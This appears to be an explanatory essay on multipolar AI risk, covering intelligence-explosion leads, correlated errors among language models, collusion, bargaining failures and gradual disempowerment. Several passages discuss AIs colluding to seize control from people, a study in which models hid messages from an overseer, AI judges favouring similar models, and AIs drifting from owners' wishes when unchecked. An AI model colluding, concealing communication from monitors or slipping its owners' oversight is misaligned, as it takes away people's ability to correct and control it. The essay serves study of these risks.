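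In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will soon make research much faster. They estimate that computing power for training was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms and improvements after initial training each added roughly another threefold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow fast enough for the world to make a century's technological progress in under ten years.

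MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An attack made entirely of software would speed up more than one that required new factories or weapons.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also reported that month finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

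These findings are compatible because Claude may be leading the parts of the work that are easiest to hand over, while the rest may still determine how fast the work goes. The index also covers only one company, so it cannot show whether a leader is increasing its lead over others.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to find it.

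Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.2% and also makes AI 0.5% more capable. If each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by another 1%, the total effect is 0.2 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.7%. Because this is below 1%, percentage growth slows down unless people add more labour or computing power. If each 1% of capability raised the rate of improvement by 2%, the total would be 1.2% and growth would accelerate by itself. This threshold of 1 is much like the one for *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

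Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index to estimate how close AI is to this point. To reach it, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the figure has been rising and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

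The 9% estimate also gives a rough idea of how much a lead helps. OpenAI led Anthropic by six points in April 2026, which would make its research about 1.7 times as productive at 9% a point, or about 2.3 times at 15%. Anthropic still caught up within weeks, perhaps because its researchers were using a stronger model than any it had released, or because the advantage is smaller than the estimate implies.

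### What could hold the feedback back

Full automation of AI research would not guarantee runaway growth. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas may become harder to find. Progress may also have to wait for human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) and calls the growth assumptions behind rapid self-improvement scientifically implausible.

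The speed of feedback could matter as much as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity. If a developer needs six months to train and adopt a better research model, a rival seven weeks behind can start the same process well before the leader benefits. But if the delay shrinks to a few days, the leader can complete several rounds before the rival finishes its first.

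Researchers at competing companies are now studying the possibility of an intelligence explosion together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Two months later, in the title of an update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project said that an intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all". Even if this forecast came true, it would not settle the question about leads, since several developers could go through an intelligence explosion within weeks of one another.

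### Whether slow adoption limits a lead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the expectation that AI will suddenly transform the world. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

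The gap between stages is easiest to see in software. In slides on the same work, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, AI code editors as a product, and people making simple apps as early adoption. A developer six months ahead in methods may still have to build products, win customers and wait for them to reorganise their work, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a leader could take over an economy by selling better AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a leader could attack its rivals, because a leader can break into their computers without their adopting anything. Slow adoption in hospitals or banks also does little to slow AI research, since AI developers are among the quickest to use their own products. Slow adoption would protect rivals mainly if a successful attack needed physical resources or the cooperation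 of many people.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, relies less on adoption. He expects several competing systems because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up and competitors are close together. These reasons would apply even inside an AI laboratory, so they challenge the idea of a runaway leader more directly. The last reason could stop being true if a leader did pull away.

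### What would tell the two views apart

People on each side can explain away much of the evidence against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their worldview and the superintelligence worldview can each seem almost true by definition to those who hold it. They also warn that readers who adopted their view after GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. One model's success or failure is therefore a poor test of either worldview.

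A better test is how the lag between developers changes as AI takes over more of their research. If self-improvement favours the leader, the lag should grow from weeks to many months, even between developers with similar computing power; otherwise it should stay about the same. Public scores are not enough to measure this, because developers hold back some of their best models. Developers would have to disclose when their internal models first reached each level of ability.

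Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could share, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures could reveal an acceleration before it appeared in released models.

A growing research lag would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since it might bring the leader little power outside the laboratory. The test of their view is whether a developer with a much stronger private model can use it to gain something that rivals cannot win back once they have caught up, such as control over the supply of chips or lasting access to the rivals' computers. If a developer did this within a few months, slow adoption would not have limited its lead. If several developers had leads of a year or more and none did this, the case for a decisive advantage would be much weaker.

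## Whether separately built systems stay separate

A world with many AI developers could behave much like a world with one system if the developers' systems all failed or acted together. This could happen because developers may train their systems on the same data, build them on the same base model, train one system on another's outputs, or depend on the same suppliers. The systems might also reach an agreement among themselves.

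### What correlated errors cost

Errors are correlated when one system is more likely to be wrong on the cases another system gets wrong. Suppose three AI tools check software for faults, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the tools are identical, they all miss the same 10%, so the second and third catch nothing the first missed.

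The faults that real tools miss probably overlap in part. Suppose three tools each miss 10% of faults, including the same 5% that none of them can detect, and their other misses are independent. Together they miss about 5% of faults, fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent. Adding more tools that can't detect those same faults would never bring the rate below 5%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

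Kim, Garg and colleagues (not the Kim and colleagues who tested teams of agents) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

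Random choice is too low a baseline for judging whether models share mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more mistakes on average than this adjusted baseline predicted. Some of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model. The cause affects the remedy, but in either case shared mistakes reduce the protection gained by using several models to check one another.

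More capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Accurate models often agree by chance, so the measure of similarity adjusts for this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Two models with the same accuracy that match on 91% have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues also counted different wrong answers as disagreement and used the probability each model gave to each answer. Similarity rose with ability and was only slightly higher on harder questions.

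Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. For a group of *n* judges, the paper converts the average error correlation, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers.

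| Group of judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

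The mixed group's errors were the most independent, but a vote among the three leading models from different companies was more accurate. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

Wrong reference answers could explain part of the 0.56 correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong on the same questions. When judges are marked wrong 8% of the time, errors in 3% of the reference answers would produce a correlation of about 0.36 even if the judges' real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong reference answers on the open-weight judges and found little, but those judges err so often that a few wrong reference answers hardly matter.

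Correlations between pairs of tools can also hide how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three tools each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, and any two of them miss 20 faults in common. All three miss 20 faults if every pair shares the same 20, but none if each pair shares a different 20. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The count is small, and errors in the answer key or automatic grading could account for some of the 17.

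A majority vote among models may be wrong even when some of them have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it doesn't happen. The human figure also comes from a separate study.

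### Similar answers where there is no right one

Models may also converge on tasks without a correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar their answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

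Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. They found that answers expressing different ideas typically scored 70% to 72% for similarity, so a score of 75% is weak evidence of a shared idea. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare the models with people. Some of the effect remains despite this criticism, since very high scores were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas. In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time mentioned a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

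Tieman and Markou found almost no difference in shared mistakes between the pairs of models whose answers were most and least alike in meaning. A better predictor was how well a computer can compress two models' texts together, which detects shared patterns in how the texts are built. The pairs most alike by this measure shared about twice as many mistakes as the least alike, after correcting for chance.

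### Shared training and copied outputs

Developers train on much of the same public text, and many products share a base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, in their larger group of models, sharing an architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Buyers can't always tell which models are related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

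Training one model on another's outputs can spread errors. If a leading model wrongly treats an unsafe programming function as safe, a rival that learns from its code may pick up the mistake and pass it on to models trained on the rival's output. Errors can also spread through AI judges that several developers use to select training examples. Copying also limits what a model can learn from its teacher. In experiments with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

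These mechanisms are plausible, but the measurements do not show how much each contributes. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as judges from one company (0.40), and could not identify the cause. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. That experiment was small, but both findings suggest that a buyer should measure whether two models fail on different cases rather than infer it from who made them.

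Using several models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models failed independently. The paper also warns that attackers could exploit what models share, for example by planting false material in public data that many developers use.

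### Shared suppliers

The leading developers rely on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power, so a failure at one supplier could stop many AI tools at once, even if the tools never made the same mistake. Suppose three tools are each out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are out together 0.0001% of the time, but if a shared data centre causes every failure, all three are out together 1% of the time. Similarly, if developers hire the same outside evaluator, a gap in its tests could let the same flaw through in all their models.

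When many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar AI systems, researchers call it a monoculture, after the farming practice that lets one disease destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can lead to worse decisions even without the sudden shock that people usually fear. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that supplies both firms.

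For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time and exactly backwards otherwise. The vendor's is correct 88% of the time and backwards otherwise. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks for itself** | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| **Firm buys the ranking** | 6.01 | 5.40 |

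Each firm does better by buying the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. But when both buy it, each gets 5.40, less than the 5.48 each would get if both ranked candidates themselves. If its own ranking misleads the first firm into hiring the worst candidate, the second may still spot the best one. When both use the vendor's ranking, they make the same mistake and neither hires the best candidate.

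The loss in this example is only about 1.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds such losses in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect on individuals can be larger. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure wrongful exclusion. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has fewer real second chances than there are other firms.

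### Whether AIs would act as one party

Separately built AI systems can make the same errors without communicating. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AIs would also bargain with one another and act as one party against people.

AIs with different goals could still want such a deal. Suppose people control 60% of the world's resources and two AIs control 20% each. If by working together the AIs have a 90% chance of taking everything, and they would split it equally, each can expect 45% on average. Both would prefer this to their current 20% if they care only about their average share, even if one wants to prove theorems and the other wants to build factories.

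Drexler replies that agreement among differently built systems is hard to reach and that people can make it harder. In the example, closer monitoring might cut the chance of success to 50%, so each AI could expect only 25%. People could then offer either AI a larger share, such as 30%, for exposing the plan. Operators could also restrict messages between AIs, or reward one AI for finding faults in another's work.

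Drexler's reply is stronger when many systems decide differently. If a plot needs ten AIs and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it, it stays secret 35% of the time. If the ten are copies of one model that always make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time. Ten products built on one base model may therefore give little more protection than one.

The research on shared errors supports this concern only indirectly, because two models can make the same mistake about Colombian law and still have conflicting goals. But an AI can be lenient when checking a similar model, even without any agreement between them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71%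 of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Lack of trust is a further obstacle to a deal among AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AGIs could make credible promises to one another, and an AI that expects its partner to seize everything afterwards has less reason to join. If they are right, AIs are less likely to unite against people but more likely to fight each other, and the reverse holds if AIs learn to make binding promises. It is therefore inconsistent to expect that AIs will keep the peace through reliable agreements but be unable to collude.

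### Whether a plural world would last

Agreements among AIs could also keep any one system from dominating. A leader that can beat any one rival may still lose to several, and the rivals have good reason to combine before it outgrows them all together. Suppose the leader has 30 units of power and three rivals have 20 each. If the leader's power grows by 20% a year and theirs by 10%, it will match all three together after about eight years. The coalition protects its members permanently only if the leader's growth slows or they use those years to limit it.

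Competition might also affect which AIs survive. Suppose two AIs begin with equal resources that grow by 10% a year, but one uses some of its resources to look after people, which reduces its growth to 9%. After a century, the other has about 2.5 times as much. Small differences like this could favour AIs that neglect people, even if no AI ever attacks anyone. A rule that every AI must support a certain number of people might not solve this, because an AI under competitive pressure would look for a way to comply using as few resources as possible.

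People who are more hopeful about a world with many AI systems think communities could start with narrow AI tools they already understand, and adopt more powerful ones only as they get better at governing them. They also point to the Montreal Protocol, which committed countries to phasing out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer before substitutes were affordable at scale. Sceptics reply that giving up those chemicals cost relatively little, whereas an AI with fewer restrictions could bring enormous profits and military power. They add that violations would be easier to hide than to detect.

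Both sides accept that the arrangement needs a way to stop AIs or developers that break the rules. The enforcers could be people, AIs or both working together, but they would have to be strong enough to overrule any member. If they could do this everywhere, they would amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with many separate AI systems operating under it.

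## How many tools can do great harm together

Separately built AI systems could do great harm without uniting against people. They could get in one another's way, compete for resources, or react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Some could also do serious damage alone, even if they were good at only one kind of task.

### Harm from a single narrow tool

Critch and Krueger think certain abilities might let an AI system change the world unstoppably. Two of these, fast replication and manipulation, could be narrow skills. As an example of the power of persuasion, Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's influence through language.

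Critch and Krueger also explain why an unstoppable change would probably be fatal. People need oxygen, clean water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most ways a technology could transform the planet would therefore kill everyone unless somebody took care to prevent it. This argument does not yield a probability of extinction, because developers would presumably take some care, and Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell how much would be enough.

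Existing narrow tools are far less powerful than this, but some are still dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) showed that a tool for finding medicines could also design poisons. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons. Somebody would still need materials, equipment and skill to turn one of these molecules into a weapon. Tools for attacking computers require less outside help, because software can act directly on the machines it reaches.

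How much harm a narrow tool can do therefore depends heavily on what people connect it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale or let them influence important decisions. The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how often this would happen.

### Miscoordination

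Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing.

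Miscoordination is possible even when every agent is competent and well-meaning. Suppose two self-driving cars are ahead of an ambulance on a narrow road, and it can pass only if both pull over to the same side. Each cell gives the first car's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second car pulls left | Second car pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **First car pulls left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First car pulls right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

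If the first car assigns probability *q* to the second pulling right, pulling right is worth 10*q* to it and pulling left is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it should pull right if *q* is above one half. There are therefore two stable solutions, both cars pulling left and both pulling right, and their payoffs are equal. The cars would block the ambulance half the time if each chose at random, and every time if one had learned to expect "right" and the other "left".

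Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one to follow American rules, where drivers pull right for emergency vehicles, and the other to follow Indian rules, where drivers pull left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to both models, which then chose what to do. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without this training failed in 2 (5%).

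The models' failure is not surprising, because the experimenters gave them incompatible rules. But the result shows that training a tool to follow local rules well can make it worse at working with tools from elsewhere. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. If two agents share a goal, one can announce its plan and the other has no reason to deviate from it. The danger remains where agents must act before they can exchange messages, or do not realise that they need to communicate.

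### Conflict

Better communication helps less when agents want different things. Suppose two AI-run fishing fleets share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 25 tonnes, the stock recovers fully and they can repeat this every year. If each takes 40, only 20 tonnes remain, which grow to 40. If each then takes 20, the lake is empty. Each fleet has caught 60 tonnes in total, less than the 75 it would have caught in three seasons at 25 tonnes. But a fleet that expects its rival to take 40 has little reason to leave fish behind.

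Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues also report that in a military simulation, all five models controlling eight nations escalated at times, even from neutral starting conditions. These models are now old, and we may learn little from a simulated war about how a government would use AI in a real one. But the fishing example does not depend on poor reasoning, so more capable models could face the same problem.

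AIs could also fight because neither can tell what the other would accept. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over computing power worth 100 units, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. There is a 25% chance that B is strong and would get 60 units from a fight, leaving 20 for A. Otherwise B is weak and would get 20, leaving 60 for A. A does not know whether B is strong or weak.

If A offers B 60 units, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 40. If A offers only 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets 20. The low offer is worth 65 to A on average (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20), so A makes it, and they fight a quarter of the time. When they fight, both do worse than they would have with a deal that gave B 65 units and A 35. A can't rely on B's word that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

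In this example each AI does the best it can for its owner. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) raises this concern, arguing that a world with several advanced AI systems has a distinct risk of catastrophic bargaining failure, which aligning each system with its developer's wishes would not remove. It also argues that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs, and that developers are better placed to solve it than the more far-sighted systems that come later. Developers could do so by making their separate systems compatible or by building one system jointly.

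AIs may be able to solve the problem themselves. If two AIs could inspect each other's code, they might be able to prove how strong they were, which people usually cannot do. Hammond and colleagues take this possibility seriously but note that most of the relevant results are still theoretical. They also warn that general progress in AI may not prevent such failures, which come from an incentive to hide information rather than a lack of ability.

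### Collusion

In markets, people want rival tools to compete. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, this raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition.

The researchers found no increase in margins at stations with no local rival. If the software had raised margins elsewhere simply by judging better what drivers would pay, it would have raised them at these stations too, so the pattern suggests collusion. The algorithms probably learned that cutting prices only led a rival to cut its own. Nobody had to tell them to cooperate, which makes it hard to prove that anybody broke the law.

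AI agents might also hide their cooperation. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much weaker GPT-2 never did. The researchers had told the models to try, so the study doesn't show that models would do this unprompted.

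### Small errors that add up

Tools can do harm together even when their goals hardly matter. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article several times in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers, and after each rewrite tried to answer the questions from the new text. It got about 96% right at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

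A steady loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce this fall. An editor who checked only one rewrite might think little had gone wrong. However, the test does not show how much of the loss came from false statements, because leaving out a fact also makes questions about it impossible to answer.

Feedback between tools can make errors grow much faster. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook up to about $24 million. Suppose one bot always charges slightly less than its rival, and the other always charges 27% more than the first. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raise the price by about a quarter every round, so the price of a $100 book would pass $1 million in about 40 rounds.

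### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

No one bought the textbook, but a similar loop in the US stock market briefly wiped out a large amount of value. The two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year.

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, a large investment company started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts. These contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies.
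2. The programme aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings.
4. Their selling increased the volume, so the programme sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target was 900, and if the volume doubled, its target doubled too.
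5. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.
7. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had paused or withdrawn. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

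The main share indexes fell by a further 5% or 6% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The selling programme and the high-frequency algorithms worked roughly as their owners had designed them to. The harm came from how they reacted to one another, and none of the owners could see the whole feedback loop.

People still dispute how much each party contributed. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Deliberate abuse may have made the crash worse, though it too would have done so through the reactions of other people's algorithms.

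The crash ended quickly partly because a single exchange could halt trading in the contracts. If a similar loop ran through the tools of many companies in many countries, there might be no single place to stop it.

### Danger that no one developer creates

Critch and Krueger extend this concern to the development of AI itself. Their first category of extinction risk, Type 1a or "uncoordinated" development, covers cases where no single team is mainly responsible for building the dangerous system.

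In an example from Critch and Krueger, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks one key ability, so it is not dangerous. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Some people in each group might see the danger coming, but both groups could still have commercial reasons to continue, much as countries do with carbon emissions. Critch and Krueger compare the gradual build-up of such published components to pollution.

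The example does not fully support the claim that nobody is responsible. Group A deployed a system that could find new algorithms and add them to itself without anyone's approval, and a cautious developer might have prevented that. But Group A could not have tested how its system would behave with an algorithm that did not yet exist.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch says the most likely way for AI to cause extinction is through side effects of competition among many AIs and their owners. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells a story about how this could happen.

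Companies start using AI tools to assist managers, and soon the tools do most of the managing. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries, trade more and more with one another until together they can keep producing without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web".

The companies supply people with cheap goods, so it is difficult to show in court that they harm anyone. Regulators cannot keep up with their transactions. By the time people realise that the companies are not protecting people's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

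Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so the others have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing companies to automate, whoever goes first.

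Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, he argues that fixing or shutting down individual AI systems might not prevent the outcome, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

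The story is an illustration, not a forecast, and its last steps are the least convincing. Competition explains why companies would automate, but it does not by itself explain why companies that still had human owners would destroy the air those owners breathe.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI system malfunctions or tries to seize power.

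For example, a state that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If it instead raised most of its money from a few automated companies, it would have more reason to please them. The companies could then use their influence to weaken the laws that protect everyone else.

This mechanism is plausible, but people could lose economic importance without permanently losing control. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but still have a great deal of political power because they can vote. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it. People who hand work to AI still have such a means if they can overrule, replace or stop using the systems. A full argument that disempowerment would be permanent would have to explain how people lose each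 of these options.

### Whether the tools would have to fail their own users

Some critics think that Critch's production web depends on a more familiar problem, which is AIs failing their own users. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would not let them suffocate. It would warn them about the danger, help negotiate an agreement with other companies, and spend money on clean air if air became scarce. On this view, the best solution would be to build AIs that do what their users want.

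Critch replies that serving users is a matter of degree. At first, a board might meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. If rivals then stopped such meetings and moved faster, the board might tell its AI to do the same, even after the AI warned that its decisions would suit the board less well. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none would want to do so alone. On this view, the companies lack an agreement among themselves.

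The critics respond that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a standard example of misalignment. They also doubt that looking after people would be much of a handicap. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of what they produce, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its owners, and each company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time the others had grown 10,000-fold, the company reinvesting 95% would still be more than two-thirds the size it would have reached by reinvesting 99%. Governments would have plenty of time to notice the difference and tax the others.

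The critics are right that the story requires AIs that serve their owners imperfectly, but Critch is right that competition could lead owners to accept such AIs. How far owners would go depends on how much time and work they lose to supervision. A board that could check its AI properly in one afternoon a month would gain almost nothing by giving up the meetings. But if checking took months and halted the company's work, few boards could keep doing it unless their rivals did too.

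The critics' argument also applies only to the people whom the AIs serve. A factory's AI could do what the factory's shareholders wanted and still poison a river that only other people drink from. People with no shares in any automated company would have to rely on governments to protect them, and those governments might by then depend on the same companies for revenue.

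## How tools from different builders can coordinate

AI tools from different builders could avoid many of these harms if they could make agreements and keep them. Two self-driving cars could agree to pull over on the same side, and two fishing fleets could agree to limit their catch. To reach such agreements, the tools have to exchange messages and settle who does what.

Tools can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. The two cars could each announce a plan in a format both understand and still choose opposite sides. The fleets could agree to take 25 tonnes each, and one could still take 40 that night. Engineers have made far more progress on exchanging messages than on the other stages.

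### Who gives way in a warehouse

Warehouses often need robots from several makers. Representatives of companies including FedEx, Procter & Gamble and DHL told MassRobotics, a robotics non-profit, that no single supplier could do every job. Until recently, owners usually had to give each maker's robots a separate zone or pay a specialist to connect the makers' software, as O’Shei (2026) explains in *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*.

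ISO 21423:2026, a new international standard, gives these robots a common format for reporting their position, speed, condition and availability for tasks. It also covers messages to doors, lifts and business software. According to TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces*, the standard formalises an earlier one from a MassRobotics working group.

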